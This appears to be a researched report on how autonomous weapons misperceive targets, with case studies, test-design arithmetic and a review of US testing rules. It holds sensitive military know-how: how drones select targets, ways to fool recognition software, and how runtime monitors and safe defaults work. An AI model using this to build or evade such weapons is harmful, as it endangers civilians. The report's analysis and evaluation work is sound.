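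The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report it summarised publicly in 2005. It counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot wrongly attacked two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But if those nine missiles and two aircraft were all that the batteries fired at, 18 percent of their targets were friendly. The share is this high because real targets were rare, as with the 2,000 civilian vehicles on a road. The board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software. The same over-reliance contributed to the Uber crash.

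The Tornado case has the strongest evidence in this section. The Patriot crew survived and could testify, investigators had access to the equipment, and an allied government wanted an explanation for the deaths of its airmen.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026

On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. One of them, a fixed-wing Molniya, was approaching a petrol station when it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. RBC-Ukraine reported two dead and nine wounded that day, and the death toll later rose to three. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

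Most of what is publicly known about the drone comes from a New York Times investigation, Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Many other outlets have retold it, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Times relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and a forensic team that examined the wreckage. By their account, the attack went like this:

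1. Before launch, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. On the way, its computer compared the camera's view with stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. Near the station, the software looked for types of object that it had learned to recognise, and chose one as its target, most likely the propane tanks.
4. The drone hit the apartment building before it reached the tanks.

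The investigators worked for one side in the war, but the Times checked part of their account. Officials showed its reporters the remains of two similar drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computer module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin minicomputer. But the Russian news site Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

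### Did the drone choose its own target?

The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and Ukrainian officials say that none of the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio, but it doesn't show that they chose their own targets, because a drone can also follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the Times report, includes this objection and the reply that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip.

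The reply is weaker than it sounds because the module also held the terrain images. Matching those to live video takes a fair amount of computing power, so a drone that used its camera only to navigate could need the same chip.

The software is better evidence. According to Kramer, the module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the code and see what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the drone could select a target by itself. But a list of target types doesn't show which object it selected on July 6. Investigators would need a record of its last detections to establish that, and none has been reported. The claim that it selected the propane tanks is an inference from its destination and the target list, which is why the Times' sources say "most likely".

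Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine had recovered at least one of these drones before. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. At that point no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip it contained.

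Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how much of the target selection was left to its software. The propane tanks at one petrol station could arguably be a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive. But the operators apparently did not choose an individual tank, and they could not intervene once the drone was on its way. Hindustan Times treats this as the difference from ordinary terminal guidance. In either case, the drone was not searching the city for anything it could recognise.

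### Why did it miss?

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the petrol station. Neither version identifies the cause.

Recognising a target and flying to it are separate tasks. The software may have found the tanks while the drone flew too low, turned too slowly or met a gust of wind. The software may have lost sight of the tanks behind the building, and the drone carried on towards their predicted position. The software may not have found the tanks before the drone crashed, or it may have mistaken something on the wall for a tank. Only the last would be a false recognition, and the published evidence does not favour it over the others.

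Better perception might not have protected civilians here. If everything had worked, the drone would probably have blown up propane tanks at a civilian petrol station, possibly killing more people. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol station pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If so, people had decided before launch to attack civilian sites.

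Nothing reported about the strike suggests that fog, rain, heat or poor light contributed to it, and there is no evidence that the software misread what people were doing. The propane tank is the only target type investigators have named in connection with the strike, so the software may have had no function for detecting people. That would be a serious omission in a weapon aimed at a city, but it is different from misclassifying a civilian as a soldier.

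Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If the detector learned mainly from simulated images, it might do worse on real propane tanks, much as detectors trained on synthetic haze did worse on real haze. According to Tom's Hardware, the city's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to confuse the recognition software, but it is not known whether this works.

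Nobody can say whether the crash on July 6 was typical, because the numbers of other flights, hits and misses are also unknown. Antena 3 reports that Russia began testing AI-guided Molniya drones in May, months after it started similar tests with another model, the V2U. Some of the V2U tests involved only terminal guidance.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In a 2021 report, a United Nations panel of experts described fighting in Libya in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces attacked commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted them down, and that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

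The panel described what the weapons could do, but it did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or anyone who had died in one. Many news reports nevertheless took its account to mean that a machine had killed people autonomously for the first time. STM, the manufacturer, responded that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying this after the publicity, but it had earlier promoted the drone's autonomous features, so its statements do not settle whether a Kargu-2 selected its own targets.

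The panel's account is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 was present in Libya. It contains no information about what any drone's camera recorded or how the software labelled it, so it cannot support a claim of misperception. Misperception is still possible, which is troubling because retreating soldiers may include wounded men and men trying to surrender.

### A Ukrainian developer's claim

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. According to a summary of the report in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar,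 just west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The two descriptions are compatible, but both rest on the same source.

The drones had no link to their operators. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "you cannot see the video, nothing". The deaths were therefore inferred from later flights by human-piloted drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Such flights can find bodies, but because artillery and piloted drones are also in heavy use at the front, it would be hard to establish what had killed them.

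Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know about the test, but he also has an interest in the subject. He sells drones, is developing an autonomous system for intercepting aircraft, and thinks Ukraine should relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account, and those rules give it a reason not to. The claim is plausible, since the necessary technology existed in 2024, but he is the only witness for it.

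Repetition can make such a claim seem better supported than it is. By August, Tom's Hardware was mentioning the 2024 killings as background to the Zaporizhzhia strike without saying that they were unconfirmed.

Even if every detail is true, the test is not a case of misperception. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw. If so, a drone that hit a surrendering soldier or a farmer would have been working as its developers intended. Such a strike would be a recognition error only if the software was supposed to tell these people apart from its targets.

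### Minab: a database error

In late February 2026, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The US military was using AI on a large scale to help select targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running in the Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These facts alone do not show that a machine mistook the school for a military building.

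The known failures instead involved outdated information. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, says that the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database. Officials later reviewed the site several times without updating its entry. The military used seven-year-old imagery.

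Commanders could have asked for target vetting, an extra check of the underlying intelligence, but it is not clear whether they did. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

It is also unclear whether the AI tools suggested this target. Vals AI's later tests with satellite images of the school are not evidence of what happened in February, because they used different software and pictures.

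The remedy depends on the cause of the error. If a detector had mislabelled a recent image, developers would need to retrain it and test it on more schools. But even the most accurate detector could not find a school in a picture taken before the school existed. Fixing the reported failures would require connecting the databases and checking the age of each entry. Recognition software could help with this. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing the target list with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

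### Grading the cases

The grades below separate two questions that news reports often merge: whether the event happened as described, and whether a machine misperceived something.

| Case | Evidence for the event | Evidence of machine misperception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | good: two participants' accounts | good: a plausible physical cause, but no public data |
| Tornado, 2003 | strong: official inquiry | strong: aircraft classified as a missile |
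| Hornet, 2003 | strong: official inquiry | strong for an error, but accounts of its cause differ |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | strong for the deaths, fairly good for self-selection of a target | none so far: the cause of the miss is unknown |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | fairly good for its presence, weak for autonomous attacks | none |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | weak: one interested source | none |
| Minab, 2026 | strong for the strike, fairly good for the outdated data | none so far |

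None of these cases shows a learned recognition system failing in combat because of weather or because it misread a person's behaviour. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, since several things would keep them out of the public record.

An attack drone normally destroys its own computer when it explodes. Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did about the Russian drones partly because some failed to detonate and because Russia had not encrypted the modules, so investigators could read the code. They also see mainly the drones that come down on their own side. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, oversaw tests of a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and told the Times that the tests killed no civilians. Ukraine would struggle to prove this because any wreckage is in Russian hands, and Russia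 would have its own reasons to dispute it.

A drone without a radio link also sends no video home, so its developers may learn only that it did not return. Antena 3 reports that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film the strikes, and that spies in Zaporizhzhia are thought to report the damage. Footage of the impact would show a drone hitting a wall, but not the box the software had drawn around the detected object or the confidence score beside it. Even a crewed command centre can fail to keep a record. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the 1983 alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

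Armed forces also have good military reasons to keep perception errors secret. An enemy could use a published error rate for fog to decide when to move, and a list of shapes the system misidentifies to decide how to arrange plastic sheeting. Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind it.

Some perception errors are never recorded as errors. If a drone fails to recognise a tank and crashes in a field, its unit will probably record a lost drone. If it mistakes an enemy lorry for a tank and destroys it, the unit may record a success. Investigators are most likely to look closely when the victims are allies, or civilians in a city that their own side controls, as in Kuwait and Zaporizhzhia.

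This would also make it hard to enforce a treaty that allowed terminal guidance but banned drones that choose their own targets. As Hindustan Times notes, the two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. Inspectors would probably have to work out from the wreckage which kind was used.

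## How can such failures be found before deployment?

Combat leaves so little evidence of perception errors that developers have to find most of them before a weapon enters service. A sensible test programme starts with cheap tests that cover many conditions and ends with expensive ones that cover few. Testers run the software on recorded images, then on the same images altered to imitate bad weather, and then in simulation. After that, they test the equipment in weather chambers and on ranges, where people can play soldiers and civilians.

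### Listing the conditions

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a long list of conditions that testers can start from. The weather conditions include temperature, humidity, cloud, precipitation, wind, sun angle and visibility. The terrain conditions include vegetation, buildings, snow and ground colour, and the background conditions include vehicles, wildlife and bystanders. The guidebook estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions.

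The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Passing a test in light rain at noon is therefore weak evidence that a system will work in light rain at dusk.

Testers divide each condition into a few levels. They might choose five kinds of weather, four light levels, four terrains and five human behaviours (walking, crawling, carrying a load, surrendering and lying wounded). The levels should have physical units where possible. "Visibility of 500 metres" is better than "moderate fog" because another team can repeat the test and an operator can compare the figure with the weather outside.

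Testing at different levels of severity is most useful near the point where performance collapses, which testers can find by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a detector works at 1,000 metres of visibility and fails at 100. A test at the midpoint shows which half contains the limit, and five such tests narrow it to a range of about 28 metres. This works only if performance falls steadily as conditions worsen. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) found a steady decline for about three-quarters of the ways they altered camera images. Simulated lightning was an exception. It did the most harm at a middle strength, so a search by halves could have missed the worst case.

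### How many trials are enough?

A trial here means one encounter, such as one pass of a drone over one scene, which the system handles either correctly or not. If the system fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

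To claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 trials without a failure, or about 473 if they plan to allow one. They can't repeat the 300-trial test until the system passes, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time will pass about once in 20 attempts.

The five kinds of weather, four light levels, four terrains and five behaviours make 400 combinations. Supporting the 1 percent claim for each would take 120,000 trials, or more than six years at 50 a day. Combination testing reduces the work by requiring only that each pair of conditions, such as fog and dusk, occur together at least once. Weather and behaviour form 25 pairs, so the plan needs at least 25 combinations. In this example, a careful choice of 25 also covers all the other pairs.

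| What the plan covers | Combinations | Trials, at 300 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every pair of levels | 25 | 7,500 |
| every group of three levels | 100 | 30,000 |
| every combination | 400 | 120,000 |

The smallest plan, with 25 combinations, assumes that most faults depend on only one or two conditions, so it can miss a fault that depends on three. Suppose the software misses crawling people only when it is snowing at dusk. Weather, light and behaviour can combine in 100 ways, and the plan tests only 25 of them, so there is a three-in-four chance that it leaves out this combination. Testers can add combinations by hand if they expect them in the planned campaign or if an error there would be especially harmful.

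Suppose the testers can run only 300 trials, 12 for each of the 25 combinations. If none of the trials produces a failure, the average failure rate over that mix is probably below 1 percent, but the rate for any single combination could still be as high as 22 percent. If a fault appears a tenth of the time in fog at dusk, 12 trials in those conditions would have a 28 percent chance of missing it.

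All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but 300 frames of one tank in one field are much closer to one trial than to 300.

### Recorded and altered images

The first tests use labelled recordings from places, seasons and cameras that the developers did not use in training. These tests are inexpensive and quickly expose large gaps, such as a vehicle type that the detector never recognises. But archives contain only what people happened to film, so they have little footage of, for example, tanks in freezing fog.

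Testers can fill some of the gaps by altering clear images. The software company Kitware developed the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) for this as part of a Pentagon programme for AI testing tools. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) says the toolkit is meant for testers who must check a developer's claims without seeing the model or its training data. It can add haze, change the brightness, blur the image as vibration or poor focus would, or simulate water drops on the lens. Some alterations model the optics and the sensor, so testers can test how much vibration a detector tolerates before the camera needs a stabiliser.

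Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* works through an example with one drone photograph, in which a common detector finds 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. The program adds haze at 30 settings from 0 to 2.7 and compares the detections with those from the clear picture. The mAP score, calculated with a lenient overlap rule, falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at about 2.5. As an example of what a tester might conclude, Kitware says that the detector already misses small and distant objects at 1.0 and that use above 1.5 would need mitigation or retraining. Water drops give a more erratic curve because their position matters as much as their number, so Kitware recommends repeating that test with several random arrangements.

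This is a demonstration, and a real test would need many images. It also uses the detector's own clear-weather detections as the correct answers, so a car that the detector missed in clear air never counts as a miss. A perfect score therefore means only that the haze did not change the results. The haze setting has no unit of distance, so testers would have to find the visibility in metres that causes the same loss before they could turn a setting of 1.5 into a rule for operators.

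Testing with one image alteration usually can't stand in for testing with another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of software that counts people in crowds, compared how the models ranked under each alteration. Of 253 pairs of alterations, only the unexpected pair of lens flare and haze produced nearly the same ranking. A developer who has tested blur therefore still has to test rain. Software also can't convincingly change the viewpoint of a flat photograph, because a picture of the front of a tank doesn't show its rear.

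### Checking altered images against real weather

Looking realistic is a weak test of synthetic weather. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026), people preferred the new method's foggy images to an older method's in 93 percent of 440 paired comparisons. But when the researchers trained detectors on the new synthetic fog and then trained them further on real fog with standard settings, the synthetic images hurt performance. After they changed the settings, the gain over using real fog alone was at most 0.0117 mAP.

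Comparing measured properties of synthetic and real images is a somewhat better check. *CrowdCC* used two image statistics that distinguish real rain from clear weather and two that distinguish real snow, and adjusted its synthetic weather until these statistics fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real images. It acknowledges that this does not show whether the models that do best in synthetic rain also do best in real rain.

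To find out whether synthetic fog affects detectors as much as real fog does, testers have to run the same detectors on both. They could photograph parked vehicles on a clear day and again from the same spots in fog, while an instrument measures visibility, then add synthetic fog of the same visibility to the clear photographs. If recall falls by 20 points in the synthetic fog and 40 in the real fog, the synthetic fog understates the loss by 20 points, at least for that site and camera.

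Such paired images are scarce, and even unpaired ones are few. Taylor and colleagues mention Foggy Driving, a collection of 101 images of real foggy road scenes. If a detector failed on 20 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true failure rate would run from roughly 13 to 29 percent. A test set this small would reveal a collapse in performance but could hardly distinguish between two good detectors.

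Improvements need the same check, since developers can tune a model to the program that alters the images. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) found that models that scored better on artificially altered images were at best modestly better at handling the natural changes between video frames. This fits the earlier finding that low-light training did not help on real night photographs.

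### Simulation and the moving vehicle

A simulator generates the whole scene, so testers can change the viewpoint, the weather or a person's path and keep everything else the same. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested the detection of small drones in simulated scenes that differed only in weather. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false detections barely changed. Falling leaves made almost no difference. Real snow might have a larger or smaller effect.

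The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends running the system's actual software in the simulator and comparing the results, including their variability, with those of live tests. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing because a simulated world leaves out things its builders didn't know mattered. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes in three densities of fog, likewise advises validating any result on real measurements. Simulation can also be slow. Some decision software runs only in real time, so 120,000 two-minute trials would occupy one simulator for 167 days.

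Tests on single images also leave out the consequences of an error. When a guided drone turns the wrong way, its camera records a different scene, which can make the next error larger or correct the first. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured this effect with a full-size car. They prepared 72 alterations of camera and lidar data, tested them on recordings, and then fed those that ran fast enough into the car's software while the car drove along a public street at 20 km/h. They tested two driving systems, one that turned camera images directly into steering commands and one that found obstacles by lidar and planned a path around them.

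Errors on the recordings only moderately predicted failures on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical order. None of the five most harmful cases on the recordings was among the five most harmful on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40, and two cases were in the top five on both measures. A filter that kept only fine detail barely changed the steering on recordings, yet one run with it ended in what the researchers classed as a collision. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much steering error on recordings as the filter did, but the car finished its route with them at full strength.

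Averages over many frames hide short gaps. In the successful lidar runs, the software tracked at least 94 percent of nearby vehicles on average. It still lost parked cars for moments at a time, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think this disrupted the path planner. Their study covers one car on one street, so the correlations may not hold for a drone. But a drone in terminal guidance also steers by what its software detects, which is a good reason to test it in flight before relying on its image scores.

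After testing on recordings and before testing on the road, the researchers ran the alterations on the car's own computers, a step called hardware-in-the-loop testing. Two detailed snow simulation programs took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan, well over the limit of 0.2 seconds, so the road tests used cruder simulated snow. For a drone, the same step can show that a detector runs too slowly on the onboard processor or that the processor overheats.

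### Weather chambers and ranges

A weather chamber produces real droplets, cold and condensation on the lens, and it can reproduce them the next day. Its main limit is size. Mohamed and Huang mention a lidar fog model that other researchers based on measurements in a chamber 30 metres long. In 500-metre visibility, a dark vehicle 250 metres away keeps about 14 percent of its contrast. Testers can reproduce that contrast at 30 metres by thickening the fog until visibility is 60 metres, but the vehicle will appear eight times as wide in the image as it would at 250 metres. A scale model or a wider lens can correct its size, though each introduces other differences. Chambers also lack sun and wind, and they rarely have room for a drone to manoeuvre.

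On a range, the drone flies over real ground with its real camera, and errors actually change its path. However, the testers have to wait for the weather. If a range has 30 foggy mornings a year and a crew completes ten independent trials on each, 300 trials take a year. Commanders may be tempted to accept the fair-weather results and postpone testing in fog.

Tests on ranges can also easily repeat the flaw in the MSTAR radar images, where software could identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Testers should therefore move the vehicles, borrow others from different units, dirty them, burn a few, and keep the final layouts secret from the developers.

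### Testing with people

To test how well a weapon interprets human behaviour, testers need to know what the participants intend. They can use role-play, assigning one person to surrender, another to pretend to surrender and a third to look for a lost dog. The weapon carries no explosive, and its computer records when it would have attacked.

Scripting such tests makes them repeatable but too easy. A script that tells participants to stop, drop the rifle and raise both hands may describe the same gesture that the developers filmed for training. Testers can get more varied behaviour, of the kind that defeated DARPA's detector, by giving participants a goal instead of a gesture: "You want the drone to spare you, and you don't know which signals it understands." The tests should include some participants who cannot raise both arms.

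Test scenes with civilians should include objects that could be mistaken for weapons. The same person can walk the same path carrying a rifle, then a hoe, then a crutch, then a camera tripod, so that any change in the software's output must come from the object. Test scenes with casualties should include people lying partly under rubble or under a blanket, being dragged, or crawling towards the drone for help.

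Even unscripted actors are a biased sample. They are mostly healthy adults who know that the drone is harmless. They don't shake, bleed or freeze in terror, and they tend to make their gestures visible to the camera. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used the SARD collection, in which actors pretend to be injured or lost. A high score on it shows that a detector can find people lying the way actors imagine casualties would. Footage of real surrenders and casualties would help correct this bias, but armies release it selectively, and testers often can't confirm what the people in it intended.

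The number of participants matters more than the number of repetitions. Suppose 20 people each perform 15 trials, and the software makes no error. If each person's trials resemble one another with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the total, 300, and m is the number per person, 15. With a modest ρ of 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 79, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4 percent, not 1. If the outcome depends entirely on the person, they are worth 20, and the bound is 14 percent. Twenty volunteers can't represent every build, gait and style of dress in a population anyway.

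Testers should also show the drone's video to soldiers who don't know the assigned roles. If the soldiers can't tell the hoe from the rifle either, a better model probably won't solve the problem, and the drone needs a better camera or a closer view. If they can, the video contains the information and the software failed to use it.

### From test results to an operating envelope

Engineers turn test results into an operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the system has been shown to work and may be used. The envelope might allow attacks on vehicles only in daylight, with visibility above 2 km, no snow on the ground and at least 40 pixels across the target. Engineers should set each limit from a measured curve of performance against that condition, with some margin.

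A system may fail inside its envelope when two conditions are near their limits at once, for example if testers found the fog limit at noon and the light limit in clear air. The envelope can also omit a condition that nobody considered, such as a white tarpaulin over the target. And the weather may change after launch, putting a drone outside its envelope by the time it arrives.

Users may also deliberately use a system outside the conditions it was designed for. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets that crews learned to use against moving vehicles. People still controlled where that bomb went. But if a unit sends an autonomous drone trained on summer fields into a snow-covered town because nothing else is available, the drone has no crew to notice what has changed.

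### Runtime monitors and safe defaults

A runtime monitor checks during the mission whether the system is still inside its envelope. The guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software that has authority to intervene and put the system into a safe state. Simple monitors can be effective. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure ambient light directly, so it is easy to guard against the darkness in which their detectors failed to detect anyone.

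A light sensor can't detect snow on the ground, though, and a monitor that relies on the detector's own camera to measure fog may fail when the detector does. An independent sensor avoids that problem but adds weight and cost. According to the guidebook, it is also hard to define a safe boundary in many dimensions at once, and a monitor requires extra computing and verification.

False alarms accumulate as well. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks will interrupt about 70 percent of 20-minute flights, if its errors are independent. Crews would soon want to switch it off. Requiring several warnings in a row would prevent many of these interruptions, but it adds delay, just as requiring several detections does.

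Once the monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe default, but for a weapon in the air no default is safe everywhere. Handing control to an operator fails if the enemy is jamming the link. Circling uses up the battery, and flying home may take a live warhead over friendly troops. A drone that disarms itself and crashes can still injure somebody, and the enemy may recover its software from the wreckage. The right default depends on where the drone is, so testers need to trigger each one. They can cover the lens, cut the radio or overload the processor, then check that the system responds as planned and in time.

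### Why a retrained model needs retesting

Developers often respond to a failed test by retraining the model on the conditions it failed in. Lambertenghi's group did this with altered images. On a wet road and with mud, glare or raindrops, the retrained model completed all 12 of its runs, while the original completed one of 12. However, 12 clean runs on a familiar street are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent.

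Retraining changes internal numbers that the model uses in all conditions, so fixing failures in one condition can cause failures in another, as it did for two of the three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained for low light. The results also depend partly on chance. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained one detector three times on the same data with different random starting points, its recall at the mildest low-light level ranged from 0.18 to 0.23.

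The 300 clean trials therefore apply only to the old model. Repeating even the 25-combination plan after every weekly update would take 390,000 trials a year. A more realistic approach is to rerun every recorded, altered and simulated test automatically, since these need only computer time, and then repeat a smaller set of flights. These should concentrate on the condition the update was meant to address and any others where scores changed. A new lens, camera setting or processor requires the same retesting, because it changes the images or their timing even if the model stays the same.

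Test images also become less informative with reuse. If developers see the results each time and adjust the model accordingly, they gradually fit it to those images, and its score rises faster than its performance in the field. Testers need a reserve of images that the developers never see, and they have to keep adding to it.

If a system keeps learning after deployment, a test result describes only how it behaved when it was tested. In a hypothetical example from the guidebook, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. It might then refuse to cross passable brown ground, and its operators might barely notice the change.

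## What testing do militaries require, and is it carried out?

The United States has some of the most detailed public rules for testing autonomous weapons. Its armed forces must test these weapons realistically and retest them after changes, but the rules don't set a maximum error rate or specify what weather a weapon must handle. Outsiders can't easily check how well the Pentagon follows the rules, and in 2025 it cut the staff of its independent test office by half.

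### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to put autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through developmental testing, which engineers do while they build a system, and operational testing, in which typical users operate it under realistic conditions. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, last updated it in January 2023.

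The main aim is to prevent unintended engagements, which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The risk has to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest level possible. The directive doesn't specify which levels are acceptable, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

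A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and environmental limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. A drone without a radio link can only break off, and it must first detect that it has flown into fog or over snow, which is difficult for a runtime monitor.

The directive requires the armed forces to keep testing after the first round of operational trials. After any software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. The armed forces must also watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. A system's first winter in service would arguably be such a change, but the directive doesn't specify how large a change has to be or how much of the original testing to repeat.

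Testers also have to show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. This would help if a detector mistook tractors for tanks, though the retrained model would need its own tests.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check that there is a realistic test plan. In the second, they look at the test results and check that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and its use. The table applies these rules to typical cases.

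| Weapon | Testing required | Senior review required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| drone that steers itself to a tank an operator chose | yes | no |
| supervised gun that defends a staffed base against incoming missiles | yes | no |
| drone that searches a valley for any tank of a given model | yes | yes, twice |
| the same drone after a substantial change in its algorithms or intended environment | yes | yes, twice more |

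The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the separate testing requirements, so an urgently needed drone should still go through trials.

Whether a move to a new environment requires a new review depends largely on how broadly officials word their approval. Sending a drone approved for desert use to a snowy forest would probably count as a substantial change and require a new review, but it might not if the drone had been approved for "land operations".

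It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through the review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Lawfare later found no evidence that this had changed. A classified programme could have gone through the review without the public knowing, but outsiders have no example of how strictly officials judge the test results.

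The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon, although many people believe it does. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that such myths inside the military created unnecessary barriers to autonomy.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive unless it counts as part of a weapon system. CSIS proposes a wider definition that would bring more of this software under these testing rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update of the definitions.

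### Has the Pentagon issued the 2026 update?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline was September 3, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Any changes to the directive's testing requirements are therefore unknown.

The Pentagon may have met the deadline without releasing a public version. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for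 critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

NSPM-11's definition of robustness could make testing more demanding. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas reliability means performing as required "under given conditions". Robustness in this sense is the opposite of brittleness. The 2023 directive only requires testers to confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a detector designed for clear weather could arguably meet that requirement without being tested in fog.

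If the updated directive adopts the new definition, testers will have to use weapons outside their operating envelopes and measure how quickly performance declines. But the memorandum sets no minimum for performance in those conditions. It also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a programme manager could count lengthy weather trials among them.

The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House must review the methods before any are published, and some may remain classified. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for these systems, if Congress provides the money.

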